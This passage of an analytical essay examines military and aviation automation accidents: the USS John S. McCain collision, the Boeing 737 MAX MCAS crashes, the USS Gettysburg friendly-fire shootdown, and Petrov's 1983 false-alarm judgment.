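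The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". However, it did not include the design in the probable cause, so its report only partly supports the view that the software was mainly to blame.

The Navy had evidence of the design problem before it charged anyone. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) referred to "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. It also criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on sailors used to older equipment. Even so, in January 2018 the admiral in charge of discipline recommended courts-martial for Sanchez and the chief petty officer. The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and both men pleaded guilty to dereliction of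 duty. In 2019 a Navy spokesman still maintained that the navigation system had not played a major role.

By then the Navy had ordered every destroyer captain using the system to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had tried to do. A year after that order, the Navy required captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control.

### The return to physical throttles

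In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would bring back physical throttles and simplify the screens. It had surveyed crews after the collision, and they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. Levers suit this problem because a sailor can see and feel when one is further forward than the other. Levers alone would not restore the consent step in backup manual mode.

At the end of 2019, the Navy planned to fit the new controls to newly built destroyers and 32 existing ones over the next seven years. It gave the job to Northrop Grumman. Some current and former Navy officials told Miller and colleagues that the slow pace worried them, since ships waiting for the new controls would keep the old ones.

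### Ding's theory of software acquisition

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the McCain collision to argue that the causes of such accidents often lie in how armed forces buy software. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses on the "waterfall" model of development, in which officials fix the requirements first and users try the system only near the end. Hawley criticised the same practice after the Patriot shootdowns.

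Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways. It produces confusing controls, it leaves hazards undiscovered because developers don't know how crews will use the equipment, and it makes known faults hard to correct. He offers this as an addition to two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems where trouble spreads quickly. According to research on high-reliability organisations, experienced people and a strong safety culture can prevent them. He thinks both start too late, once the equipment is already in service.

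Ding tests the theory on four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In another, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although their Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing. The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with earlier systems, told Ding that he had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some sound objections, including that display space was limited and the radar was imprecise.

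Ding's fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software group, built a flight-planning tool through repeated trials with its users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the number of flights overloaded the tool, and the group made several fixes within 12 hours with users' help.

The McCain collision fits much of the theory. The Navy modernised the bridge without consulting its own human-factors specialists, and it surveyed the fleet only after ten sailors had died. Replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens also went against existing Defense Department design standards. A trial with ordinary bridge crews could well have shown that they lost track of who was steering.

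The case fits less well with the idea that feedback arrived too late to change the design. Northrop Grumman revised the system so often after 2011 that the controls differed from ship to ship, and the Navy eventually changed the throttles. But for years, the people who could have ordered changes received little feedback. A Navy official told Miller and colleagues that the database for tracking faults in major ship systems contained no report mentioning the IBNS until 2018.

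One likely reason is that sailors had found ways to cope with the system's problems. On the McCain, where the Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician, sailors usually responded to a fault by rebooting the system. Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen to keep an accidental tap from moving the rudder. One component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told crews to delete some before reaching that number. Crews were also told to disconnect the feed from a worldwide ship-tracking database when it overloaded the system.

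The last two fixes were official, so they were not strictly workarounds, and they show that some officials knew about particular faults. But all of these measures kept ships at sea and made the problems look tolerable. Ding cites the disabled touch screens as a sign of poor design. Disabling them may also help explain why that design lasted, much as repeated resets kept AirAsia's faulty rudder limiter in service.

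He adds that researchers who study high-reliability organisations value experienced operators' freedom to bypass procedures when something goes wrong. The captain, Sanchez, had 19 years in the Navy and used that kind of freedom, but doing so made the ship less safe because he lacked accurate information about the mode he chose.

It is harder to judge how much the waterfall model adds to the risk. It was the usual way of developing military software, so it would have been used for most systems, whether or not they were involved in accidents. Ding's cases don't include a waterfall system with a good record or a failure of the alternative. Other destroyers had used the IBNS for years without a major accident, which suggests that the design caused harm on the McCain in combination with poor training and a tired crew.

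The people who maintained the software were getting some feedback. In January 2017 technicians came aboard the McCain because the system kept crashing when it combined radar images with data from the navigation computer. They could not reproduce the fault, but told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". In August he was taking the ship to Singapore partly so that programmers could fully check the system.

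## The Boeing 737 MAX: three crews facing the same kind of fault

Unlike the captain of the John S. McCain, who knew that his steering system had another mode, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that their aircraft had software called MCAS. It could push the nose down while they were flying by hand, and on three flights in 2018 and 2019 it did so repeatedly because one sensor gave a false reading. A Lion Air crew cut power to the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft left the power on, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power but later restored it, and all 157 people on board died.

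### What MCAS did

A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels on the tail. Pilots can also trim the aircraft by tilting the horizontal tail itself, called the stabiliser, so that they do not have to keep holding the column. They normally trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a wheel beside the seat by hand. A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in one-degree units, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. The two aircraft that crashed took off at 6.6 and 5.6 units.

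The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing expected them to make the control column too light to meet certification rules as the aircraft approached a stall. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down. It ran only with the autopilot off, the flaps up and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, adds that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

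The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could run as soon as the flaps came up. A full activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 units in just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop it with the thumb switches, but it could run again five seconds after the pilot released them.

Pulling back on the column normally blocks nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that protection because it had to work even when a pilot was pulling. The pilots could also cut power to the trim motor with either of two cutout switches. That stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots could only adjust the trim with the hand wheel.

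Boeing's manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The company's safety case did not require pilots to know about the system, because Boeing assumed they would notice unwanted stabiliser movement, whatever the cause, and follow the existing runaway-stabiliser checklist. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that set training requirements, and that the manuals left out MCAS as a result. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

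### Lion Air 043: a safe landing and a thin record

On 26 October 2018, airspeed and altitude readings began to disappear from the captain's display on a nearly new Lion Air MAX. An engineer in Manado reset circuit breakers and released the aircraft after the tests passed, much as AirAsia's mechanics had done with the rudder limiter. The problem returned, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor.

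The old sensor was faulty, but the replacement read about 21° too high. A proper installation test would have revealed this. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had carried one out successfully, and some of the photographs he supplied as proof were of a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043, with 182 passengers. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain knew about the new sensor because he had discussed it with the engineer. He compared the displays, decided his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer.

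Once the flaps were up, the nose kept dropping. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. After three rounds of automatic nose-down trimming, the captain decided he had a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser trim. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the trimming resumed almost immediately, so he cut it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

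Moving the switches was a step in the runaway stabiliser checklist, not a workaround. The crew improvised more afterwards, when they flew on to Jakarta with no autopilot, one unreliable set of instruments and a continuous stall warning, and the captain enlisted the off-duty pilot to monitor the flight path and check that they skipped no checklist items. He reasoned that they could continue because the aircraft was controllable, the weather was good and none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

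KNKT calls the decision to continue "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. On one of the others, the crew pulled a circuit breaker after about 40 minutes to silence the shaker.

In the maintenance log, the captain wrote that the airspeed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator feel system had come on. He left out the stick shaker because he thought it was a result of the faults he had listed. He also did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand to keep the aircraft flying, and the crew had returned the switches to normal after landing.

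An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure sensing equipment, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests. The tests passed, and he released the aircraft at 02:30. The troubleshooting instructions for the reported symptoms did not include checking the angle-of-attack sensor values. A cockpit alert that the two sensors disagreed would have led him to that check, and Boeing had intended every MAX to have the alert. But the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing had discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

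The captain also wrote in an electronic safety report that a trim system was "running to the wrong direction". This was the closest anyone came to describing what MCAS was doing. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30, two hours after the aircraft crashed. The captain had sent the same information to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and treated it as a routine technical problem.

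The Indonesian report, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, lists the missing details about the stick shaker and the runaway stabiliser checklist among the crash's contributing factors. A full log entry might not have led the engineer straight to the sensor, but it would have made it much easier to recognise that flight 043 met Indonesia's definition of a serious incident, which requires an official investigation. The aircraft would then probably not have flown the next morning. It is less certain that a fuller entry would have helped the next crew directly, because the voice recorder captured no discussion of even the faults the captain had logged.

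### Lion Air 610: twenty-six commands in six and a half minutes

Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang at about 06:20 local time on 29 October. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. When the flaps came up two minutes later, MCAS ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for flaps again. Extending them stopped MCAS for nearly three minutes, though there is no evidence that he knew why.

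The crew then raised the flaps again, with no discussion on the voice recording. In the remaining six and a half minutes, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain usually returned the stabiliser to more than 5 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

The captain had asked the first officer for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he took more than three and a half minutes to find. One step was to compare airspeed readings once the aircraft was in trim and stable, which MCAS made impossible. The crew told air traffic control about a flight-control problem but did not declare an emergency, and controllers gave them eight heading instructions. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

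The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much he had been trimming. The captain's steady trimming may have hidden the fault from the first officer, much as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 in 1985 hid a loss of engine power by correcting for it. The first officer pressed the thumb switches too briefly, and over four activations the stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled with up to 103 pounds of force but could not hold the nose up, and the recording ended one minute after he had said "I have control".

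KNKT notes that the first officer's training records showed repeated difficulty handling the aircraft, and that the captain's records showed a need for better crew coordination. The airline had called the first officer at four that morning for a flight not on his schedule, and the captain had flu.

### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, then the wrong ones

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive, both telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trimming. Ethiopian Airlines' records show that it carried out the directive by revising the flight manual. On paper, its pilots therefore had a warning that neither Lion Air crew had received.

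Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. The captain had 8,122 flying hours and the first officer 361. The times and positions below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor reading goes wrong; stick shaker starts | About 5.6 |
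| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects after 32 seconds | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS runs for about 7 seconds; captain trims up for 9 | Back to 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | Crew moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command; motor has no power | 2.3 |
| 05:41:56 | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | 2.3 |
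| About 05:43:11 | Power is back on; crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches. The crew used them 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, but the stabiliser was still far more nose-down than before MCAS activated. The captain's nine seconds of trimming had cancelled only about seven seconds of MCAS, because the thumb switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At that rate, he needed roughly 11 more seconds of trimming to return it to 4.6 units. The FAA's directive said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power, but it did not present this as essential.

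With the power off, the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column, with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft soon passed its limit of 340 knots and reached 360 to 375. At such speeds the air pushes so hard on the tail that the hand wheel can be extremely difficult to turn, especially while someone is pulling on the column.

After about two and a half minutes, the captain said that pulling together was not enough, and then "Put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The flight recorder then logged two electric trim inputs from a pilot. It logs these only when both switches are in the normal position, so investigators could confirm that the power was back. The inputs were too short to help. When MCAS ran again, the nose went from slightly up to nearly 8° down in three and a half seconds. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500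 knots.

Soon after the Lion Air crash, Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. The crew that coped, on Lion Air 043, used the cutout switches, but so did the crew of Ethiopian flight 302, which crashed. Both crews also restored the power, and MCAS started again on both flights. The Lion Air captain was at about 17,000 feet and immediately cut the power again, and his crew could turn the hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew were only about 6,200 feet above the airfield and flying too fast, with the stabiliser already far out of position.

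### The three-second assumption

Before certification, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS ran when it should not. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabiliser only 0.81 units, and a pilot can counter that with the column alone. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require Boeing to analyse systematically which single failures, such as one bad sensor, could cause the hazard.

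Boeing tested the hazard by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but it did not reproduce a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker, conflicting displays and several alerts at once. KNKT also found that MCAS never moved the stabiliser by the full 2.5 units in the tests, the limit Boeing had introduced when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations. They judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement completely. Suppose the stabiliser starts at position s, MCAS lowers it by m units each time and the pilot restores r units. After n rounds its position is

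s − n(m − r).

If the pilot restores as much as MCAS takes away (r = m), the number of rounds makes no difference, as Boeing assumed. If the pilot restores less, the shortfall accumulates. The first officer of flight 610 lost about 1.3 units a round, so four rounds were enough to take the stabiliser almost to its limit.

On both Lion Air flights, the pilots began pulling on the column within two or three seconds, but they took longer to start trimming. The crew of flight 043 needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser, and the crew of flight 610 never did. Three seconds was a fair estimate of how soon a pilot would resist the movement, but it was far too short for diagnosing the fault.

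The signs were also less clear than Boeing supposed. It expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, but another function on the 737 often turns the wheel automatically during takeoff and climb. Even the captain who dealt with the fault successfully blamed that function in his safety report. Boeing also reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again after a pause.

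### How much the Ethiopian crew contributed

According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS in their probable cause. Their head, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS "early and attentively", according to Africanews (2022).

The US and French agencies both objected publicly to the Ethiopian bureau's final report, which is rare. The NTSB (2022) published its comments after the bureau left them out of the report. It accepted that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their failure to control engine thrust. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings. France's BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, thought poor coordination between the pilots had also contributed, particularly before MCAS first ran.

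The Ethiopian bureau's own timeline supports much of this criticism. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was running, although the checklist for unreliable airspeed calls for disconnecting it. The engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight, which raised the speed and made the hand wheel harder to turn. The crew also cut power to the electric trim before they had trimmed the aircraft. When they restored it, they did not hold the thumb switches long enough to correct the trim.

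But the sensor fault made some of these mistakes more likely. It stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, and the pilots got no explicit alert about this. The captain's display also showed a speed lower than the true one. He had both a stall warning, which normally calls for more speed, and an overspeed warning, which calls for less.

The NTSB was right that better handling could probably have saved flight 302, and the Ethiopian report is weaker because it leaves the crew out of its probable cause. But this does little to excuse the design. Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a fault that most of them had never practised correcting, and the warnings issued after the first crash still relied on them to do several things in the right order within about a minute.

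### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. The FAA approved Boeing's changes in November 2020. The software now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. Auto GCAS on fighters has a similar safeguard. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot hold the nose up with the column alone.

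Boeing made the alert that warns pilots when sensors disagree work on every MAX and revised the checklists. The FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, including on MCAS, so the airlines lost the saving on training that MCAS had helped to secure.

European regulators went further and allowed pilots to pull the circuit breaker for the stick shaker, which had distracted all three crews, once the pilots had established that the warning was false. This made the unofficial fix in Boeing's records a written procedure.

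## The USS Gettysburg friendly-fire incident in 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet. Sailors on the Gettysburg knew that their equipment for recognising friendly aircraft kept failing, but the team on watch believed it was working at the time.

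The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with heavy redactions and no names.

### A cruiser that had mostly sailed apart

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the carrier strike group, meaning the carrier and the ships that sail with it. The ship belongs to the same class as the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and has a newer version of the same Aegis combat system. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first of its class to be extensively modernised, which made it the most advanced of those still operating.

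The crew had little practice working with the carrier. The Navy cut the whole group's planned training together at sea from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Even those two days were rushed, and one official complained to investigators that the group had no time to find out what did not work and try something else, Marine Corps Times reports. Once deployed, the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown.

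On 21 December the Truman launched its first strikes against the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg took no part in planning them. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit involved. Some of the cruiser's watch team did not know when the strikes would take place or how the jets would return.

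### Four sources of identification

A warship uses identification friend or foe (IFF) along with other information to tell a returning jet from an incoming missile. The Gettysburg had four main sources of information, and all of them had problems that night.

| Source | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | The ship's system malfunctioned |
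| Link 16 data network | Each aircraft's own report of its identity and position | Frequent losses, including about three hours that evening |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A second radar picture, from above | Its radar malfunctioned |

The IFF system failed intermittently and in several ways, according to the investigation as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Sometimes the display was out of date or did not show replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. At other times the replies did not match the tracks in a separate network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification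 systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but does not name the source.

Link 16's role at the moment of firing is less clear. The evening's long outage ended more than two hours before the launches, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets lacked friendly symbols. In Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, said the ship's equipment for handling the aircraft's position reports was deficient. But *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, from the naval history blog Station HYPO, relays a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 when the ship fired. Martin's account deserves more weight because he was responding to questions about the Navy's investigation.

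The radar gap probably mattered because a crew that follows an aircraft continuously can remember what it is. If the track breaks and a contact then appears close to the ship, the crew has to identify it again. The Gettysburg's radar returned to full coverage only shortly before the launches.

### The night of the shootdown

The strikes launched at about 17:00 UTC, and Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 UTC. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the group expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this had surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

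Commanders then ordered the defending jets back to the carrier. At about the same time, a new team took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls the ship's weapons. Some messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had similarly assumed that no friendly aircraft had entered the zone before them.

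The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:25 the ship fired at the first jet, a tanker that had recently refuelled the second. The tanker's pilot saw the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards him.

About a minute later, the second crew saw another missile heading toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the jet shook as the missile passed behind it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

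The strike group's lawyer, who was not aboard the cruiser, had spotted the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the lawyer noticed friendly markings, or "blue tracks", on a contact that the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The blue tracks suggest that some equipment in the group had identified the jet correctly.

Marine Corps Times quotes the finding that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to stop for "almost five minutes" after the first report of the engagement. Both launches came within about the first minute. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but a later one could only have protected the other aircraft still in the air. TWZ also mentions cease-fire calls that people ignored or did not hear.

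### Carrying on with faulty equipment

Accounts of the investigation describe the IFF faults in some detail but do not mention any substitute the crew used while the system was unreliable. For example, the crew could have required a voice check with the carrier before firing at any unknown contact when the IFF was down. As far as the public record shows, they kept using the equipment between failures, and the strike group did almost nothing to address the faults.

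Continuing to operate with intermittent IFF faults was a workaround only in the loosest sense. It kept the ship at its post, as AirAsia's repeated resets kept the A320 flying, but it did nothing to compensate for the loss of IFF. Crews tend to carry on through intermittent faults because the equipment usually starts working again before anyone has to decide what to do without it. Withdrawing the group's air-defence ship during a missile campaign would also have had obvious drawbacks, though a rule for operating without IFF would have had much smaller ones.

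Crew members told investigators that IFF problems were frequent. But according to The Washington Times (2025), the team that took over the watch that night did not know the system was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

That belief changes what a missing reply means. Suppose a working IFF gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Then

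P(no reply | missile) / P(no reply | friendly) = 1 / 0.02 = 50.

Suppose a team thinks a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. If the IFF is working and the contact doesn't reply, the team should become 98% sure it is a missile. If the IFF is completely dead, neither a jet nor a missile will produce a reply, so the team should remain at 50%. The percentages are invented, but they show how much could depend on whether the team is told about an IFF failure at the change of watch.

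The crew also did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, according to TWZ, so the information did not reach people who could have repaired the equipment or limited the ship's role. However, early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg share tracks and identities with other units, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online. Senior officers therefore had a general warning, but apparently not a current account of which functions were failing and how often.

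Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its crews' proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and support one another better.

The IFF check that commanders in northern Iraq introduced after the 1994 shootdown protects against a faulty transponder on the aircraft. The known faults on the Gettysburg were in the ship's equipment, so a jet could pass a check with another unit and still appear as unknown on the ship's screens.

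### The captain and everyone else

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They considered all the information available to him and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the team's skills.

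His own account offers some support for this. He had questioned the reassignment of the strike jets that evening, so he knew the flying plan had changed and had reason to be careful about which aircraft were still out. But investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

Investigators thought other people could also have prevented the shootdown. According to passages quoted by Task & Purpose, people across the strike group had enough information and time to do so but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on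 the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is close to automation bias, which Hawley's team found among Patriot crews after the losses of 2003.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little training as a group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention the equipment, although the full investigation lists the ship's deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the decision. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown, so "mechanical" may exclude software.

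But faulty software does not explain why this particular ship fired. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Gettysburg was the only one to shoot down an American fighter in that campaign. If most of the others had similar faults, its separation from the group, its exclusion from the planning and the change of watch probably explain the difference. The Navy has not published how severe the faults were on each ship, so this comparison is only suggestive.

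It is fair to hold a captain responsible for knowing whether his ship can recognise friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg's captain could have made sure each new watch knew the state of the IFF, but he could not rewrite Aegis software or restore the eight days cut from the group's training.

It isn't clear what happened to him as a result. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy also uses "relieved" for an ordinary handover of command, so he may not have been fired. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official said that measures against those involved could range from requalification for watch duty to proceedings under military law, but declined to say who had received which.

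### Repairs and retraining

Between the incident and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials said they had worked with the manufacturers to fix the IFF software across the fleet, but that the wider effort was still under way. They also announced 15 training initiatives, and the Navy set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes lessons from accidents. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

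The software repairs address a cause that discipline could not have fixed. The training is harder to judge because the Navy has released little about its content, including whether an outgoing watch must now tell its replacement which identification equipment has failed. The aircrew had worried early on that nothing would change. Their accounts of the shootdown reached social media through a third party, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another one.

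### The F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026

US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six people on board ejected safely. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three, but *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still described that claim as uncorroborated in June, which suggests that no inquiry had been published by then. It also relays Iranian pilots' claim that their low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, or whether anyone was working around a fault.

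## Departures from procedure that prevented harm: Petrov in 1983 and Qantas 32 in 2010

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that a warning of American missiles was false. In 2010 the pilots of Qantas 32, a badly damaged airliner, declined some of the steps that its warning computer listed. Unlike the team on the Gettysburg, which believed a false picture and fired on its own side's aircraft, these people doubted what their equipment showed them, and nobody was hurt. Neither case was a simple act of defiance, although people often cite both as proof that human judgment should override machines.

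### The satellite warning of 1983

By 1983 the Soviet Union was using satellites to watch American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket engines. Its ground radar could not detect a missile below the horizon. The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide whether to react, as Korducki explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Computers at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow, analysed the satellite data.

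Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged this an error. The computers then reported four more launches. As the US National Park Service notes, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the two countries were very tense.

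Petrov's job was to watch the warning network and notify his superiors of an impending attack. Soviet doctrine called for retaliating before incoming missiles landed, so his superiors would have had little time to check a warning. When the network signaled an attack, Petrov reported a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

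Petrov later gave three reasons, according to Physics Today. The main one was that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Some invented numbers show how the first two reasons work together. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if the system caught every attack, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Suppose also that only one attack in a hundred would start with as few as five missiles, while false alarms were nearly always small. The chance that this alarm was real then falls to about one in 10,000. But if the tension that autumn made an attack a hundred times more likely, the chance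 rises to about 1%, which is an uncomfortable risk to dismiss. The calculation also assumes that an American attack would rarely start small, but an attacker might have fired a few missiles at command posts first and sent the rest later.

In the first minutes, the radar screen would have been empty whether or not missiles were coming, so it was no more informative than a missing reply when an IFF system has failed. The empty screen became evidence against an attack only once any missiles should have risen above the horizon. Petrov had already dismissed the first launch by then, so that decision must have rested mostly on the other two reasons.

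### How much Petrov's decision mattered

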